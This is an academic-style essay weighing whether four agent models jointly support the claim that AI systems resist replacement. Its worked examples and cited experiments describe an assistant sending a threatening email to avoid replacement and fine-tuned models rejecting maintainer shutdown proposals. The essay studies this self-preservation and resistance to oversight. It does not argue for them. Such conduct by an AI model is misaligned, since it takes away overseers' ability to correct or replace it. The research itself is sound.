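LR₁ and LR₂ are the likelihood ratios of the separate reports. S(H) is P(E₁ and E₂ | H) divided by P(E₁ | H) · P(E₂ | H). It equals 1 if the reports are independent given H and exceeds 1 if they tend to occur together. S(not-H) is the same ratio with not-H in place of H. The formula is the same whether the reports come from instruments or models.

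On this approach, dependence reduces the value of agreement but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. In the earlier example, two agent models share an assumption that has a 40% chance of being unsound. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1.62, and multiplying these gives about 2.6. S is 1.00 if C is true and 1.35 if C is false, so the correction factor is 0.74, which lowers the combined ratio to 1.95, as before.

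The formula also answers an objection by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argued that rival models often contradict one another and so can't corroborate one another as instruments do. The formula depends on how the models' reports correlate, and contradictory assumptions need not produce contradictory reports. Newtonian physics and general relativity, for example, contradict each other but give almost the same accurate predictions for a wide range of phenomena. Dethier replies to the complaint that models contribute no new observations by arguing that a model can still show that earlier observations support a hypothesis more than we had realized.

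Dethier is right that probability theory has no separate rule for models. But the formula needs a likelihood ratio for each model, and the model of free fall has an excellent one because people have checked it against falling objects for centuries. Dethier defends idealized models by appealing to this kind of record, since past accuracy is a reason to trust a model's next result even if some of its assumptions are false. An agent model needs a comparable record with AI systems, or good evidence for its assumptions, before its support for C can count as a report in this sense. In *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, Casini and Landes (2022) also defend confirmation by models on Bayesian grounds, and they too find cases in which robustness reduces confirmation.

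### Learning what one's assumptions imply

The formula also requires a probability for the report that a model implies R, and McLoone, Orzack and Sober raised a new objection about this in 2025. According to Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (2026), they argue that accounts of confirmation by robustness have us update on tautologies. Volterra's equations imply the Volterra principle as a matter of mathematics, just as 7 × 8 = 56. Standard probability theory describes an ideal reasoner who already knows all such truths, an assumption called logical omniscience. This reasoner gives the implication probability 1 whether or not R is true of the world, so the likelihood ratio is 1/1 and learning the implication doesn't change the probability of R.

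Lehtinen replies by dropping the assumption of logical omniscience, as McLoone and colleagues had invited others to do. Actual modelers don't know what a set of assumptions implies until someone derives it, but before then they can have degrees of belief about which assumptions the derivation needs. According to Lehtinen, modelers who derive a result R from a new set of assumptions that includes X should become more confident that R depends on X. If they derive R from a set without X, they should become less confident of this, and often drop the idea.

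Volterra's first readers might have suspected that the principle held only because his equations gave the prey no hiding places. Deriving it from a model with hiding places removes that suspicion and makes negative coupling a stronger candidate for the explanation. The rules also prevent anyone from generating support by adding an irrelevant assumption, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, and deriving R again. The second rule removes that assumption because R follows without it.

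Lehtinen attaches two conditions to the rules. Modelers must have had some suspicion beforehand about at least one auxiliary assumption that turns out to be unnecessary, and they must not already know that any of the assumptions implies R by itself. The size of the gain therefore depends on what people had already worked out. Alignment researchers have known for years that the expected-utility model yields C for most utility functions, so they learn nothing by repeating that derivation.

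All of this remains non-empirical, as Lehtinen accepts. Observations can support a model's result directly, but any extra empirical support it gains from being robust is indirect. That support comes from evidence for the core, for an auxiliary assumption that every derivation uses, or for another result that depends on the same assumptions, as in climate science. Climate models that share an assumption about carbon dioxide produce both the warming already recorded and further warming in the future. If modelers can show that both results depend on this assumption and not on, say, a particular treatment of clouds, the temperature records lend some support to the forecast. When modelers run the models without the rise in carbon dioxide, the runs typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C.

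McLoone (2023), in *How to Think About Indirect Confirmation*, considers this kind of inference unsound in general but accepts it under certain probabilistic conditions. One of the main examples is Kepler's use of data on Mars's orbit to justify a claim about Earth's. Lehtinen claims only that confidence increases, and that the increase "may never be very strong".

### A dilemma for the four agent models

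The four agent models either share a core or they don't. Suppose they do, and call it K. It might be the assumption that an AI system is a single agent, or that its goals are states inside it. Their agreement then supports "if K holds, then C", and the probability of C still depends on the probability of K:

P(C) = P(K) · P(C | K) + P(not-K) · P(C | not-K)

Suppose K has a probability of 50%, and C has a probability of 20% if K is false. If the agreement raises the probability of C given K from 60% to 90%, the overall probability of C rises from 40% to 55%. Even if the agreement made us certain that K implies C, the overall probability would be only 60%. Further models with the same core can't raise it above that, because they don't show that K is true.

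The conditional would still be valuable to someone with separate evidence for K. But the agent models support it less well than the predator-prey models support the Volterra principle. The Volterra principle survived when modelers replaced the auxiliaries, but C often doesn't, since each agent model yields it only with suitable added assumptions. Kuorikoski and colleagues wouldn't regard every such failure as a defect, since some reveal a factor that matters in the real system. Here that factor is the content of the utility function, shard or character. Together, the four models could support at most "if K holds, C usually follows", and how often it follows depends on which AI systems developers build.

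Moving the auxiliaries into the core would do little to solve this problem. Each of the four models yields C if something that guides the system's actions favors an outcome that replacement would prevent, and nothing stronger opposes it. All four could share that assumption, but it comes so close to implying C by itself that, under Lehtinen's second condition, the models' agreement would add almost nothing.

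If the models share no core, Levins's argument doesn't apply, and we have to treat each model as a separate report, as Dethier does. The reports must at least be about the same thing. This is easy to check for the Volterra principle, even between the equations and the simulation of individual animals, because anyone can count the simulated animals and compare the totals with *V* and *P*. We have no similar way to translate a utility function into a shard, a character or a fixed expectation.

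The word "replacement" in C is ambiguous. A company might move its assistant to a new network but keep the assistant's name, instructions and stored memories. This replaces the agent if the agent is the old network, but if the agent is the character, as on the simulator view, it arguably carries on and has nothing to resist. If the company instead keeps the network and retrains it to play a different character, the answers are reversed. Two models could therefore both imply the sentence C and still predict resistance in different situations.

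We can avoid most of this by stating C in terms of behavior: when an AI system reads that its operator will shut it down and replace it, it will tend to do things that hinder the change, such as sending a threatening email. All four models can yield predictions about this, and the experiment by Lynch and colleagues recorded behavior of this kind. Stating C this way settles what it means, but we still need to establish whether the models are reliable. Newtonian physics and general relativity can corroborate each other because each has a long record of success. To give the agent models such a record, researchers would have to write down each model's predictions before a behavioral test and then compare them with the results. The tests would have to include some in which the AI system might well accept its replacement.

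It is hard to show both that two models mean the same thing by a claim C and that they are independent, because a translation between them can also show that they share a core. The essay that matches simulators with generative models and tokens with sensory input makes it easier to believe that the simulator view and active inference mean the same thing by C, but harder to count them as two reports. The expected-utility model and shard theory are harder to translate into each other, so establishing that they mean the same thing by C takes more care. Matching the behavior they predict would be enough, and it can leave their explanations of that behavior separate.

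## Where the mathematics of the models overlaps

When every quantity in one agent model has a counterpart in another and the equations match, deriving a conclusion in one also derives it in the other, so the two derivations count as one piece of evidence. Researchers have worked on such translations for three of the six pairs: expected utility and active inference, simulators and active inference, and shards and expected utility.

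### From preferred outcomes to expected utility

Active inference represents a goal as a probability distribution. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes an agent that supposes it has achieved its goals and infers which actions it most probably took.

In the simplest case, the agent observes the state of the world directly. Let P(*o* | *a*) be the probability it gives to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*. Let T(*o*) be its preference distribution, which gives high probability to the outcomes it wants. Expected free energy is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

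D(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · log [P(*o* | *a*) / T(*o*)]

The divergence is zero if the two distributions match exactly and positive otherwise. The agent takes the action with the smallest divergence.

Now suppose we build the preferences from a utility function, so that T(*o*) = exp(β*U*(*o*)) / *Z*. *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly T favors outcomes with high utility. The logarithm of T(*o*) is β*U*(*o*) − log *Z*. If we put this into the divergence, we get

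D(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · log P(*o* | *a*) − β Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *U*(*o*) + log *Z* = −H(*a*) − β · EU(*a*) + log *Z*

H(*a*) is the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are. Since log *Z* is the same for every action, the action with the smallest divergence is the one with the largest value of

β · EU(*a*) + H(*a*)

The translation also works in reverse. Any preference distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability defines a utility function, *U*(*o*) = log T(*o*), with β = 1.

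The entropy term favors actions with unpredictable outcomes. Suppose the assistant can choose between a plan that finishes its project with probability 0.9 and one that finishes it with probability 0.6, and its utility is 1 for a finished project and 0 otherwise. An expected-utility maximizer takes the first plan. An active-inference agent with β = 1 scores the first plan at 0.9 + 0.33 = 1.23 and the second at 0.6 + 0.67 = 1.27, so it takes the second. Its preference distribution gives a finished project a probability of only 0.73, and by this measure 0.6 is closer to 0.73 than 0.9 is. The agent takes the first plan when β is above about 1.16. At β = 10, for example, the scores are 9.33 and 6.67.

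Raising β increases the weight of utility but not that of entropy, and with *n* possible outcomes the entropy can't exceed log *n*. So if two actions differ in expected utility, active inference will rank them as expected-utility theory does once β is large enough. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) proves that as β grows without bound, the sequence of actions that minimizes expected free energy also maximizes expected reward. Entropy then only breaks ties, in favor of the sequence that leaves more options open.

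The two models differ at low β. If two outcomes are equally good, an expected-utility maximizer must consider a coin toss between them exactly as good as either, because of independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions. An active-inference agent strictly prefers the coin toss, because entropy adds log 2, about 0.69, to the toss's score. Multiplying all utilities by ten changes nothing for an expected-utility maximizer, but for an active-inference agent it is the same as multiplying β by ten.

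Standard active inference also differs from reward maximization in how it plans several steps ahead. It scores whole sequences of actions, whereas the best way to maximize reward is to start with the last decision, find the best action for every state possible at that point, and work backward. Da Costa and colleagues show that the standard form is guaranteed to match this method only when the agent plans a single step ahead. A newer, recursive form called sophisticated inference matches it over any finite number of steps, again in the limit of large β and provided the agent knows how its environment works.

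For the assistant whose threat raises the chance of finishing the project from 10% to 46%, preferences built from its utility function give the threat a score of 0.46β + 0.69 and accepting replacement a score of 0.1β + 0.33, so the threat scores higher whatever β is. Deriving the threat from expected utility, and then again from active inference with these preferences, is doing one calculation twice. The entropy term doesn't add reliable support for C either. If the threat were certain to work, it would score β, and an agent with β below 0.36 would accept replacement because the outcome would be less predictable.

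Active inference can also lead to the threat from a fixed expectation that the assistant will still be handling the company's email next month. In utility terms, this assistant values keeping its position for its own sake. The expected-utility argument for C is more interesting because it relies on instrumental convergence instead of that assumption. The two arguments therefore start from different premises, although they use the same equation. However, the active-inference premise comes close to stating C.

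### Does active inference contain expected-utility theory?

Some proponents claim that active inference does more than translate expected-utility theory into other terms. According to *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), it "englobes the principles of expected utility theory". *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) similarly holds that expected free energy underlies optimal behavior, in the sense of both Bayesian decision theory and the optimal design of experiments. If expected-utility theory were a special case of active inference, the two would have to agree wherever that case applied.

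*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) tests this claim on two examples from its proponents and one new example. The proponents' examples use a T-maze, a corridor that forks into two arms. The agent knows that one arm contains a reward of 1 and the other a punishment of −1, but not which is which. A cue in the stem shows where the reward is. The agent has two moves.

In one version, the agent can't leave an arm after entering it. The proponents claimed that an expected-utility agent would be indifferent between checking the cue and staying put. Kuhn replies that the agent only has to compare whole plans. Guessing an arm has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, while checking the cue and then collecting the reward has a utility of 1. The expected-utility agent therefore checks the cue, as the active-inference agent does.

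In the other version, the agent can leave a wrong arm and correct its mistake. A lucky guess earns 2 over the two moves, an unlucky one earns 0, and checking the cue first earns 1. An agent whose utility equals its reward is indifferent between guessing and checking, since 0.5 × 2 = 1. The proponents counted this against expected utility because they thought a good agent should be cautious and seek information. But economists have long modeled caution with utility functions that flatten as rewards grow. If utility is the square root of reward, guessing is worth about 0.71 and checking the cue is still worth 1.

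In Kuhn's new example, a paraglider chooses between two mountains. The first is 1 km high, and an attempt on it succeeds with probability 0.6. The second is 1.5 km high and offers a better flight, but an attempt on it succeeds with probability 0.4. A failed attempt ends in the chasm between them, with a reward of 0. If utility equals height, both mountains have an expected utility of 0.6. If utility is the square root of height, the first has an expected utility of 0.6 and the second 0.49, so a cautious paraglider chooses the first. The active-inference agent is indifferent because the two options have equal expected heights and equal entropies, which gives both an expected free energy of about −1.27.

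This last result depends on how Kuhn sets the preferences, which are proportional to the exponential of the height. If we replace the height with its square root, the active-inference agent also climbs the safer mountain. Kuhn recognizes that the two models can have the same preferences if active inference allows each agent its own utility function, but doubts that this fits the physicalist philosophy behind the theory. This objection is weak for AI systems, because anyone who applies active inference to them has to choose the preferences.

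Kuhn also formally connects the theories, starting from information-theoretic bounded rationality. In this version of expected-utility theory, limits on deliberation mean that the agent can shift its probabilities only a limited amount from its initial ones, as measured by the divergence. The best distribution it can reach is proportional to the initial one times exp(β*U*). Kuhn takes this as the agent's preference distribution and shows that, in fully observed problems, it leads to the same choices as active inference. (Two equations in the main text have a stray minus sign, but the derivation in the appendix ends with the correct sign.) The connection requires an assumption that Kuhn borrows from active inference, that the preferences don't depend on the action, although the distribution derived from bounded rationality does depend on it.

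In partly observed problems, where the agent has to infer the state of the world from imperfect observations, the two objectives no longer match and differ by one term. If outcomes are observations, Kuhn's bounded agent still maximizes β · EU(*a*) + H(*a*). The active-inference agent maximizes β · EU(*a*) + H(*a*) − N(*a*), where N(*a*) is the noise, meaning the entropy the observations would still have if the agent already knew the true state. Random static on a screen raises the bounded agent's score because it has high entropy, but it doesn't change the active-inference agent's score because it reveals nothing about the world.

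### The value of information

Subtracting the noise leaves the information that the agent expects to gain. Utility maximizers also value information, as the T-maze shows, although writers on active inference often present this term as an advantage over expected utility. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, measures the value of information by comparing two agents that maximize the same reward. One plans knowing that future observations will change its beliefs, while the other plans as if it would learn nothing more. The value of information is the difference between their expected rewards.

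According to Wei, standard active inference plans like an agent that expects to learn nothing, but adds information gain to its reward. This bonus partly makes up for ignoring future learning in the planning. Wei proves that the upper limit on how much reward an agent can lose, compared with the best possible policy, is smaller with the bonus than without it. The proof assumes, among other things, that every step yields at least 2 nats of information (about 2.9 bits), which Wei admits is conservative. A smaller upper limit also doesn't guarantee a smaller loss in practice.

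The bonus also applies to useless information. An expected-utility maximizer would give up no utility to learn the result of a coin toss that is irrelevant to its decisions. An active-inference agent would give up to 0.69 units of utility with β = 1, but only up to 0.007 with β = 100. Wei warns that a β that is too low may distract the agent from its task, including in sophisticated inference, which already accounts for future learning but still adds the bonus.

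More recent work treats the two models as variants of one objective. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) shows that adding priors that favor informative actions turns ordinary free-energy minimization into planning by expected free energy. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) likewise separates a term for goals from a term for information. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common objective and shows which entropy terms turn it into planning for expected reward and which further terms turn that into active inference. The further terms reward unpredictable state changes and novelty (information about unknown features of the environment), and penalize ambiguous observations.

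They then tested the planners on three small grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes in each. In RockSample, a 4 × 4 grid contains three rocks, each either good or bad. The agent can check a rock for a noisy reading of its quality, sample it for a reward or a penalty, or leave for a fixed reward. The reward planner always left at once and earned 1.00. The active-inference planner checked the rocks, retrieved 98.7% of the good ones and earned 4.01 on average. It also succeeded more often than the reward planner in Frozen Lake (95.9% against 54.5%) and Wumpus World (40.7% against 5.5%).

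In RockSample, active inference earned more reward than the planner designed to maximize reward. Checking the rocks earns 4.01 and leaving earns 1.00, so an agent that truly maximized expected reward over all available policies would not leave at once. The reward planner failed because it gave no value to what a reading would reveal about the rocks. The experiment compares two methods of approximate planning and doesn't show that the underlying standards of choice conflict.

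Active inference also has more than one version in partly observed problems. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues compare four formulas for expected free energy from the literature. All four are equal if every observation identifies the state exactly, but not in general. The definition they can properly justify leads to only two of the four. They also show that not every preference over observations corresponds to a preference over states. For example, if a sensor reports "good" 60% of the time in a good state and 40% of the time in a bad one, a preference for seeing "good" 80% of the time would require the two states to have probabilities of 2 and −1, which is impossible.

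An assistant that learns about its company from emails faces a partly observed problem. Any claim that active inference implies C for such an assistant should include the formula used. But if the preferences come from a utility function and β is high, every version gives largely the same answer as expected utility.

### Simulators and active inference

*Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs*, by Kulveit and rosehadshar, translates between simulators and active inference by matching concepts, whereas the previous translation matched equations. The terms on the right come from predictive processing, the part of active inference that deals with perception and learning.

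| Simulator view | Predictive processing |
|---|---|
| Simulator | Generative model |
| Predictive loss on self-supervised data | Minimization of prediction error |
| Self-supervised | The same, though writers often leave it unsaid |
| Incentive to reverse-engineer the physics of the training data | Learning a robust model of the world |
| Next token in the training data | Sensory input |

The essay also compares what language models and brains do. On the simulator view, a prompt is partial evidence about what kind of text it belongs to, just as sensory signals in predictive processing are partial evidence about what caused them. A language model can continue a text in many ways, much as a brain can run through possible courses of action. Like a model producing simulacra, people constantly simulate other people, including how those people would simulate someone else. Because of these parallels,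 Kulveit and rosehadshar find hardly any deep conceptual difference between the simulator view and predictive processing.

They do list some remaining differences. The simulator view assumes that the network doesn't act on the world. Active inference usually assumes that learning never stops, whereas developers train a language model and then deploy it. It also usually gives the agent fixed priors. The earlier active-inference argument for C relied on such a prior, so the translation covers how the two models describe learning but not that argument's premise.

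*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) focuses on action. It responds to Pezzulo and colleagues, who argued that living things learn their generative models through purposeful interaction with the world and that generative AI doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues consider this mostly a difference of degree. A language model's text already affects the world when people publish it, carry out the plans in it, feed it into other software or pick up ideas from it. But the model lacks a way to perceive those effects, because developers train a new generation only once a year or so. This makes language models atypical active-inference agents.

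Kulveit and colleagues name three ways the gap could close, each with tighter feedback than the one before. Text from one model could end up in the training data of the next, developers could fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously from the responses to its output. They count web search, learning within a conversation and reinforcement learning from human feedback as minimal versions of a closed loop, because what happens in deployment doesn't affect later training. All three are now routine. An assistant that sends an email and reads the reply perceives an effect of its own action, even if its weights stay the same.

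A closed loop, in which a model's outputs affect its later inputs, might produce something like goals even without fixed priors. In Kulveit and rosehadshar's example, a language model explains a formula unusually clearly, and users repeat the explanation in papers and blogs. The next training run then rewards whatever computation produced the explanation, because it now predicts the text better. Training has selected a computation that made the world more like its predictions, although no part of the process aimed at this. On this account, pure simulators are an unstable special case that tends to turn into active inference once the loop closes. The simulator view and active inference would then become less independent as more AI systems' outputs affect their inputs. Kulveit and rosehadshar add that the resulting system may not be best described as a utility maximizer, so we can't simply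 chain the two translations to turn simulators into expected-utility agents.

Whether that last step is possible depends on where the preferences in active inference come from, which is disputed. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, holds that a separate preference distribution is "not a deep feature of active inference". In one formulation, the agent prefers whatever its generative model predicts before it has chosen an action. Champion and colleagues insist on separating what an agent prefers from what its model expects, and criticize earlier work for confusing the two.

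If preferences in active inference are just predictions, we can apply the earlier formula with *U*(*o*) = log P(*o*), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to *o*. An assistant whose training text made it expect AI systems to resist replacement would then try to make that expectation true. The simulator view leads to C from the same fact about the training text, because a network that assigns resistance a high probability will write a character that resists. The two models' agreement on C would therefore count as only one piece of evidence. If preferences are separate from predictions, active inference has an input that a pure simulator lacks, and the two models could disagree.

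### From shards to coherent agents

Nobody has translated shard theory into expected-utility theory in detail, but we can say when a translation would succeed. Suppose each shard *i* has its own utility function *u*ᵢ and bids for an action in proportion to the expected value of *u*ᵢ, with a weight *w*ᵢ. The system takes the action with the largest total:

Σ *w*ᵢ · E[*u*ᵢ | *a*]

This formula is the easiest way to make bidding precise, but Pope and Turner don't commit themselves to it, and many of their shards are too simple to have a utility function. If the weights never change, the system is an expected-utility maximizer whose utility function is the weighted sum of the shards' functions, and describing it as a bundle of shards doesn't change the predicted choices.

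In shard theory, however, context activates shards, so their weights vary. For example, the assistant could have a task shard that values a finished project and a deference shard that assigns 1 to accepting the replacement and 0 to making a threat. When the assistant learns of the replacement from a forwarded email, the task shard has a weight of 1 and the deference shard has a weight of 0.2. The threat scores 0.46 and acceptance scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the assistant sends the threat. When the operator tells it directly, the deference shard has a weight of 1, so acceptance scores 1.1 and the assistant accepts the replacement. Its beliefs and options are the same in both cases, so no single utility function over these outcomes explains both choices.

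Shard theorists expect some movement toward coherence. Pope and Turner describe an infant who keeps turning back and forth between some juice and a friendly adult, and gets neither. Reinforcement should discourage this and favor plans that reconcile several shards. Shards that learn to plan might eventually negotiate with one another much as agents do, and might even seek power to protect their influence. As their compromises become more consistent, the system comes closer to having fixed weights.

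In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes one way this could happen. An agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader values. For example, someone who cares about the welfare of friends and of strangers in need may come to see both as instances of caring about everyone's welfare, and become a utilitarian. Ngo considers this the most plausible way for advanced AI systems to acquire misaligned, broad-scope goals.

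Ngo thinks shard theorists are so determined to refute the picture of a rational utility maximizer that they ignore the most interesting question about shards, which is how rational agents emerge from them. Another critic pointed out that the theory starts with rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate, with little explanation of how one becomes the other. The puzzle of how a collection of crude heuristics becomes an agent then applies to each shard. Turner replied that the question had received some attention, in one post in particular, but agreed that a substantial gap remained and mentioned working on pseudocode for how a system of shards might plan and reflect.

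The shard model lacks a rule for how the shards' weights depend on context and how they change with training and reflection. It isn't obvious that the weights would settle. Shards could reach a bargain that values fairness, so that the system would rather toss a coin between two shards than give either one everything. Such a system violates the independence condition, as the active-inference agent does at low β, so no fixed set of weights describes it.

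How much shard theory and expected utility overlap therefore depends on the AI system. If the system's weights have settled, the two models' implications about C count as one piece of evidence. If its weights still shift with the context, shard theory can have different implications from expected utility, so its support for C would be additional evidence.

### Frameworks that can describe almost anything

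If we can translate one model into another, they may agree because they have the same content. A very flexible model can also agree with others because we can make it fit any conclusion.

If we don't restrict the utility function, any behavior can be described as maximizing expected utility. We can assign a utility of 1 to the exact history of observations and actions that the behavior produces, and 0 to every other history. This works even for the assistant with shifting weights, because its utility function can include how it heard the news. But then the theory no longer predicts C or anything else. Turner studied utility functions drawn at random over such histories and found that the best policies tend to look like random twitching, with no instrumental convergence. The expected-utility argument for C depends on the assumption that AI systems care about outcomes in the world, such as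 finished projects.

Active inference has the same freedom. For any action *a*\*, we can set the preference distribution T(*o*) equal to P(*o* | *a*\*), the distribution of outcomes that the agent expects from that action. The divergence for *a*\* is then zero, the lowest possible value, so *a*\* is optimal. Proponents regard the theory's wide scope as a strength. Kulveit told AXRP that they claim to have something like a "super general theory of agency" for living systems, and *Predictive Minds* describes active inference as compatible with many computational structures and many ways of minimizing prediction error.

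Kiefer presents empowerment, the maximum occupancy principle and active inference as variations on maximizing entropy under constraints. In empowerment, agents seek control over a wide variety of future observations. In the maximum occupancy principle, agents try to visit as many future actions and states as possible, and rewards matter only because they let the agent keep going. Its proponents explicitly offered it as an alternative to theories like active inference. Kiefer also argues that occupancy-maximizing agents seem to care about survival because of a constraint hidden in how the theory separates actions from states. If all three theories were found to predict self-preservation, we would therefore have to check whether the prediction came from their common principle or from separately chosen constraints.

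Flexibility lowers a model's likelihood ratio. If we can make a model support C whether or not C is true, its support has a ratio of 1 and is not evidence for C. If two of the four independent models in the earlier illustration are flexible in this way, the combined ratio falls from 81 to 9, even though all four still agree and nobody has found a shared error.

The remedy is to specify the preferences or utilities before looking at the behavior, then check what the model rules out. Kulveit and colleagues say active inference predicts that a network trained only to reduce its prediction error will learn rich models of the world, and they cite evidence that language models do. But the simulator view assumes the same thing, so this success doesn't distinguish the two. They also explain some of the false statements that language models make. Training on snippets of text without context is like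 overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes between different years and speakers, so fantasy can seem as real as current affairs. They suggest presenting the documents more systematically, and developers could test whether this reduces the errors.

The most distinctive prediction of the active-inference model is that closing the loop between action and perception will give language models a drive to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tries to make them more like agents. A simulator that only predicts would have no such drive. Developers have since deliberately trained language models to act as agents, so the behavior of today's assistants can't confirm the prediction. A proper test would need a network that learns from the effects of its own text and has never had any other reward.

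## The shared assumption of a single agent

Two agent models with unrelated equations can still make the same error if they divide up the world in the same mistaken way. Every derivation of C so far has been about "the assistant", which reads the notice, compares its options and sends the email. These derivations all assume that an AI system has a single agent to which its goals and choices belong. This assumption is so safe for people that we seldom notice it, but it is open to doubt for language models.

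If a company runs its assistant in 200 conversations at once, the conversations all use the same weights, but each contains different text and none affects the others. The company may also move conversations between servers as demand changes and update the weights every few months. It isn't obvious how many agents this is.

The single-agent assumption makes three claims about such a system. Unity means that it contains exactly one agent at a time. A fixed boundary means that it is settled whether things like the weights, the text of one conversation or the assistant's stored notes belong to the agent. Persistence means that the agent that reads the notice today is the same one the company would replace next month. One of these claims can be true without the others. If every conversation is a separate agent that ends when the conversation ends, each agent has a clear boundary, but the system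 lacks unity and none of its agents lasts until next month.

### What each model needs

The expected-utility model requires a single agent because its formula contains one utility function, one set of beliefs and one set of available actions. If two parts of a system have different utility functions that nothing combines, the system contains two maximizers, which may conflict.

The boundary and persistence of the agent matter less than one might expect. In the earlier example, accepting replacement had an expected utility of 0.1 because the successor would probably not finish the project. Suppose the successor is instead a fresh copy of the same network, with the same goal and abilities. Accepting then has an expected utility of 1, and a threat can't improve on that. An agent that cares only about the project has no reason to care which copy survives. But if its utility is 1 only when this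 particular running copy finishes the project, accepting has an expected utility of 0 and the threat has 0.4. Expected-utility theory has no rule for what "this copy" refers to, so someone has to decide.

Shard theory drops the assumption of a single goal but keeps much of the assumption of a single agent. A baby's shards for juice and for friendly adults may bid against each other, but their bids go to one planner, and they draw on one model of the world. In theories that divide the mind into subagents, each subagent may do its own planning. Shard theory requires the bids to be combined into a decision somewhere, but that doesn't have to be the same place in all 200 conversations. The shards are in the weights, which the conversations share, while the bidding takes place separately in each one. A shard theorist can therefore treat the system as 200 decision-makers that share the same shards.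 The theory also doesn't need to assume that the agent persists, since reinforcement strengthens whatever led to reward whether or not the network represents itself as something that lasts.

The simulator view does not treat the network as an agent, but it usually treats each simulacrum as one. Janus's smuggler, for example, has one set of aims and a future that an arrest would ruin. The usual argument for C relies on simulacra being single agents, because the fictional machines that turn on their operators are mostly individuals. But a network that predicts text can also simulate a mob or a bureaucracy, and a bureaucracy can obstruct a change that none of its members has decided to obstruct. The simulator view therefore does not need to assume a single agent in either the network or the simulacrum.

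Active inference is the only one of the four with a mathematical account of where an agent ends. As Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Markov blankets of life*, a Markov blanket is a set of states that separates a system's internal states from the external ones. If *i* stands for the internal states, *e* for the external states and *b* for the blanket, then

P(*i*, *e* | *b*) = P(*i* | *b*) · P(*e* | *b*)

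This has the same form as the conditional independence of two reports, with the blanket in the place of C. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. For a language model in one conversation, the text is an obvious candidate for the blanket, with the input as the sensory states and the network's output as the active states. If the weights are fixed, the text determines everything the network computes, so once we know the text, learning about the outside world adds nothing to what we know about the computation.

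Other boundaries satisfy the equation. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe living things as nested Markov blankets. These range from the parts of a cell to the whole organism and pieces of its surroundings, and their boundaries are "neither fixed nor stable". Even coupled pendulums perform active inference as Kirchhoff and colleagues define it, so the researchers count a system as autonomous only if it can also adjust how it interacts with its environment.

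A group of agents can also have a Markov blanket. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) derives one for coupled agents under certain conditions. The states through which the members affect one another then become internal to the group, and only the states that connect the group to its surroundings remain in its blanket. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) treats a school of fish as one agent with a belief about where the water gets darker, but notes that researchers more often study the interacting members.

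In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that jointly played a gambling game with three levers. They built the group to have a blanket, then fitted a generative model to its choices, as psychologists do with a human subject. Even in this simple game, the group's model was not related in any trivial way to its members' models. Active inference therefore needs some boundary, but not a single correct one. An expectation that holds for one conversation also need not hold for the group.

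The four models need different parts of the single-agent assumption, which counts in favor of their independence. But each derivation of C adds back the parts its model doesn't need, and all four do so by assuming a single assistant that would have lasted if the company had left it alone.

### Which part of a language model would be the agent?

Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask which part of a language model, if any, could have a mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the candidates in *Where is the Mind?*. The weights stay the same across conversations, but they produce behavior too varied to fit any one character. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because one chip can process many conversations in parallel, and successive replies in one conversation may come from servers in different states. David Chalmers prefers the thread, meaning the conversation itself, even if the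 company switches models partway through. Jonathan Birch argues that almost nothing besides the transcript connects one step of the computation with the next, so the lasting conversation partner is an illusion.

Beckmann and Butlin think Birch has overlooked the cache. As a language model processes each token, it caches vectors that later steps can look up, and these contain much more information than the text does. For example, when Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before it began the second line. The cache carried this plan forward until the line ended with that word. If a different language model had taken over mid-line, it would have had the transcript but not the cache, and might have ended with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore favor the virtual instance, which is one language model in one conversation, over the thread.

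They also tested what maintains a character within a conversation. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B had drifted from its usual assistant character to one that claims to be conscious. Without changing the text, they shifted the cached vectors for the assistant's earlier words by about 15% toward the usual character, then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original cache and a language model every time with the edited one. A second small experiment suggested that the character is inactive while the network processes the user's words, so the network seems to rebuild it for each reply, partly from the cache.

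These preliminary results come from one language model, but they suggest that persistence is patchy even within a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the idea that a change of persona is a change of mind, without committing to it. If the idea is correct, a user can replace the Assistant by steering the conversation toward consciousness, yet nobody expects the Assistant to use blackmail to prevent that.

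### Moving the boundary

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether the boundary affects what AI systems choose. They trained five variants of each of five open-weight language models, for 25 in total. A model's five variants used "I" for different things: the weights, the running instance, the family of related versions, the goal and the preferences. Each identity had its own training set of 1,200 short questions and answers about what the AI system is and under what conditions it would cease to exist. Hao and Ho excluded any answer that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgment.

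Hao and Ho then presented each variant with proposals from a maintainer. One proposal was to replace the current weights with another version and delete every copy. Others would end the running process, the family, the goal or the preferences. The work would go equally well either way, so the variants had no task-related reason to object. Hao and Ho collected 64 answers per scenario. The variants were more likely than the original language models to reject proposals that would end whatever they identified with. They rejected most other proposals less often than the original models did, so the training had redirected their resistance without making them more resistant in general.

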